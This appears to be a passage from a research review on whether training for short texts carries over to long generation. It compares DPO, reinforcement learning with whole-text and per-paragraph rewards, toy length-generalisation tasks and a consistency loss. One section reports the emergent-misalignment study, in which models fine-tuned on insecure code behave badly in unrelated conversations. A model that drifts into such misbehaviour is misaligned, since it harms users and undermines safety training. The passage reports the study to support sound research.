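To improve their 9-billion-parameter model further, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), described earlier. They had about 50,000 preference pairs from ordinary chat and made 4,000 pairs for long writing tasks. Quality rose at every length:

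| Requested length | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 86.2 | 88.2 |
| 500 to 2,000 words | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 words | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| Over 4,000 words | 77.3 | 81.6 |

People comparing the two models' outputs preferred the new one in 58% of cases. The gains were larger on long requests, but the 7% of training pairs that came from long writing tasks might account for the whole gain there, so it does not show that preferences about short answers carried over. Those pairs were chosen using a score that included length, so one would expect training on them to raise the length score for the longest requests, which rose from 80 to 90. Training a model on the 50,000 chat pairs alone would have shown whether those preferences carried over.

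### Rewards for whole long texts

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that imitating example answers gives no direct signal about properties of a whole text, such as coherence. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on its own texts of up to 14,000 tokens. The reward combined a target length, a learned score for writing quality, and a check on format and repetition.

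They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 writing tasks, 40 of which asked for more than 2,000 words. The scores below are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 257-point lead means winning about 81% of the time. One version of the base model had also trained on 30 billion extra tokens, mainly from books, reports and academic papers.

| Training | Original base model | Base model with extra pretraining |
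|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 964 | 971 |
| Reinforcement learning, with planning before writing | 1,221 | 1,447 |
| Reinforcement learning, without planning | 668 | – |

Reinforcement learning without planning did worse than imitation, so the reward alone does not explain the advantage over imitation. Planning seems to have helped only in combination with the reward, since the overall score barely changed when Bai and colleagues had earlier added plans to the example answers. On *WritingBench*, however, planning made little difference even with reinforcement learning (8.12 against 8.04 out of 10).

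The comparison with imitation changed the prompts, the texts and the training signal at the same time. Wu and colleagues had also built their writing reward on the same model that served as the judge, so some of the gain may be specific to how that model scores text. Human raters preferred the final model's answers to those of two larger models, but the reward did not check facts in any detail. The experiment supports training at the intended length, but it provides little evidence about transfer from short texts to long ones, because the training and test outputs were both long.

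### Rewards for paragraphs, tested on whole reports

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which also uses reinforcement learning, comes closest to a matched test of a short training signal on long texts. It compares rewards for single paragraphs with one reward for a whole report. With paragraph rewards, the model writes eight versions of the next paragraph after the same preceding text. Another model scores each version for relevance to the question, fit with the outline, and coherence with the preceding text. Training then makes versions with above-average scores more likely.

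A single reward applies to every part of a report, so if a report has five good paragraphs and one bad one, an above-average total makes the bad paragraph more likely too. The researchers used the same optimiser and similar computing budgets for both methods, with 6,163 writing tasks. They tested the models on multi-chapter research reports, gave every model the same reference documents, and always chose the most likely next token.

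| Model | Before training | One reward per report | A reward per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

In a further control on the smaller Qwen model, the researchers scored each paragraph but used the sum of those scores as a single reward for the whole report. With this reward, the model scored 34.2. So about a third of the gain over the ordinary whole-report reward came from more detailed scoring, and the rest from crediting each paragraph separately.

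The result supports rewarding individual paragraphs, but it doesn't support training on short texts, because the model practised writing paragraphs late in a report, after its own earlier ones. The reward also compared each new paragraph with those earlier paragraphs. Leaving coherence out of the reward lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 38.8 to 36.0. Leaving out relevance lowered it to 35.0, slightly below the score before training. Rewarding individual paragraphs can therefore fail to improve the whole report if the reward omits something the report needs.

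The size of the effect is uncertain. The main results have no error margins, and dividing reports into eight parts instead of six lowered the score by 3.8 points, more than the 2.2 points gained from paragraph rewards on the same model. The effect is also measured against an unstable baseline, since training with one reward per report collapsed unless the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model. One model supplied both the rewards and the evaluation, although a different judge ranked the methods in the same order.

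Human annotators also ranked the paragraph-trained model best, with an average rank of 1.84, against 2.41 for the model trained with the whole-report reward and 2.72 for the original model. These averages add up to 6.97, but without ties they would add up to 6. Ties might explain the difference, but only if many rankings contained them. Xu and colleagues scored complete reports, so the results don't show whether quality declined towards the end of a report.

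### When a learned pattern extends to longer sequences

Toy tasks help show why some skills transfer and others do not. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, trained small transformers on sequences of up to 10 zeros and ones and tested them on sequences of up to 50. One task was to predict the average of the digits, and the other was to predict how many there were. Predictions of the average stayed accurate at every length, while predictions of the count got steadily worse beyond 10.

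Du and colleagues attribute this to the range of answers. An average always lies between 0 and 1, but a sequence of 50 digits requires an answer that never occurred in training. They also analyse a related task, adding up the digits, in a simplified network that can only multiply the average of the digits by a learned constant. After training on sequences of up to 10 digits, the best constant is about 5. For 50 digits with 25 ones, the network therefore predicts about 2.5 instead of 25.

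Changing the model's target to one divided by the square root of the length improved its predictions, which were nearly perfect up to length 35 after being converted back. By analogy, a formal tone might transfer to long texts more easily than tracking a growing number of characters and promises in a plot, but the experiment did not involve prose.

Large pretrained models can have the same difficulty. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 strings of nested brackets, each at most 40 symbols long, and the skill did not carry over to longer strings. The test used three random seeds, so one unlucky run cannot explain the failure.

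### A loss for consistency across lengths

Du and colleagues then changed the prediction loss of a real language model and kept its data fixed. They take two overlapping windows of the same text. Suppose each has 4,096 tokens and one starts 1,000 tokens after the other. At a position both windows cover, the model makes two predictions of the same next token, one with 1,000 more tokens of context. The new loss adds a penalty when the two predictions differ:

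log loss + α × [−Σ q log p − Σ p log q],

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the sums run over the vocabulary, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty encourages confidence as well as agreement, because it equals twice the predictions' entropy when the two are identical. In the earlier "yes" and "no" example, with a true probability of 70%, the best prediction becomes about 74% at α = 0.1 and 96% at α = 1. The loss is therefore improper, which may partly explain why a strong penalty did so much damage.

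The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 200 steps on 4,096-token windows from books, using an existing method that lets the model process longer inputs. LongBench-E is a set of tasks with inputs averaging between 5,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| α | Perplexity on 8,192-token texts | LongBench-E score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss only) | 6.12 | 24.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.88 | 26.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.98 | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.54 | 24.7 |
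| 1.0 | 12.92 | 19.9 |

The penalty increases the computation per step by 3% to 5%, so Du and colleagues also compared 190 steps of their method with 200 steps of log loss. At α = 0.1, the score was still 26.4 and the perplexity was 5.91. On a different set of books, the LongBench-E score rose from 22.5 to 25.3, with almost no change in perplexity.

The penalty could train a model to ignore the distant past, even when that context should change its predictions. The researchers checked this with questions about a fact hidden in a 16,000-token input. The penalty lowered accuracy from 75% to 73% when the fact was at the very beginning, but raised it from 30% to 38% when the fact was in the middle. Over a wider set of these questions, accuracy rose by 0.9 points at 4,000 tokens, 2.0 at 8,000 and 2.2 at 16,000.

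In this controlled comparison, changing the loss gave a benefit that extended beyond the training length, though the scores are reported without error margins. But the tests all used long inputs, and none had the model write a long text, where the context would contain its own mistakes.

The penalty may also be useful for measuring how well a model predicts long texts. Across seven models, its value correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of perplexity on 16,000-token texts, compared with 0.62 for log loss at the training length. Seven models are too few for a precise comparison, and several had special training for long inputs.

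### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Training can also affect a model's behavior far outside the material the trainer measures. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on code with security flaws. Such models can start behaving badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The paper proposes that the fine-tuning weakens internal structures on which the model's earlier safety training depends.

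Here the trainer changes the data but keeps the ordinary loss. The behaviour spreads to new subjects, which is different from spreading to later parts of a text. A test of losses should still include prompts on unrelated subjects, because a trainer who checks only the kind of text used in training could miss a change in everything else the model writes.

### Which effects transferred, faded or reversed

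| Outcome | Training | Test | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | Rewards for single paragraphs (Xu and colleagues) | Whole reports | The reward |
| Transferred | Consistency penalty on 4,096-token windows (Du and colleagues) | Inputs averaging up to 32,000 tokens | The loss |
| Transferred | Averages of up to 10 digits (Du and colleagues) | Up to 50 digits | Only the test length |
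| Transferred, unwanted | Insecure code (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*) | Unrelated conversations | The data |
| Faded | Answers of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words (Bai and colleagues) | Requests for up to 4,000 words | The data |
| Faded | Brackets up to length 40 (*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*) | Longer strings | Only the test length |
| Faded | Counts of up to 10 digits (Du and colleagues) | Up to 50 digits | Only the test length |
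| Reversed | Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B (Bai and colleagues) | Requests over 4,000 words | The data and much else |

None of the controlled comparisons shows a gain on short texts turning into a loss on long ones, as happens in the made-up example. But few of them included scores for the same pair of models at several lengths, so most could not have shown such a reversal.

### Missing experiments

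The most useful experiment still to be done is a comparison of two prediction losses on generated texts of several thousand tokens. It would change only the prediction loss, train several models per loss from different seeds, and score the generated texts by position. None of the studies above does all three. Generating the texts would be cheap, since five models per loss, each generating 600 texts of 2,000 tokens, would produce only 12 million tokens. Checking facts would cost more. BAFE, the claim checker described earlier, cost 7 cents per biography. At that rate, checking 6,000 texts would cost $420, and texts longer than those biographies would cost several times as much.

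Several smaller experiments would each answer one question:

- Fine-tune on the same long answers, either whole or cut into separate short examples, so that length changes but the subject matter does not.
- Train on short preference pairs only, then test at every length.
- Take the models trained with the consistency penalty and have them write long texts.
- Give paragraph rewards only for the first part of each report, then score the later parts.
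- Fine-tune a model on insecure code and record where in a long answer the bad behaviour begins.
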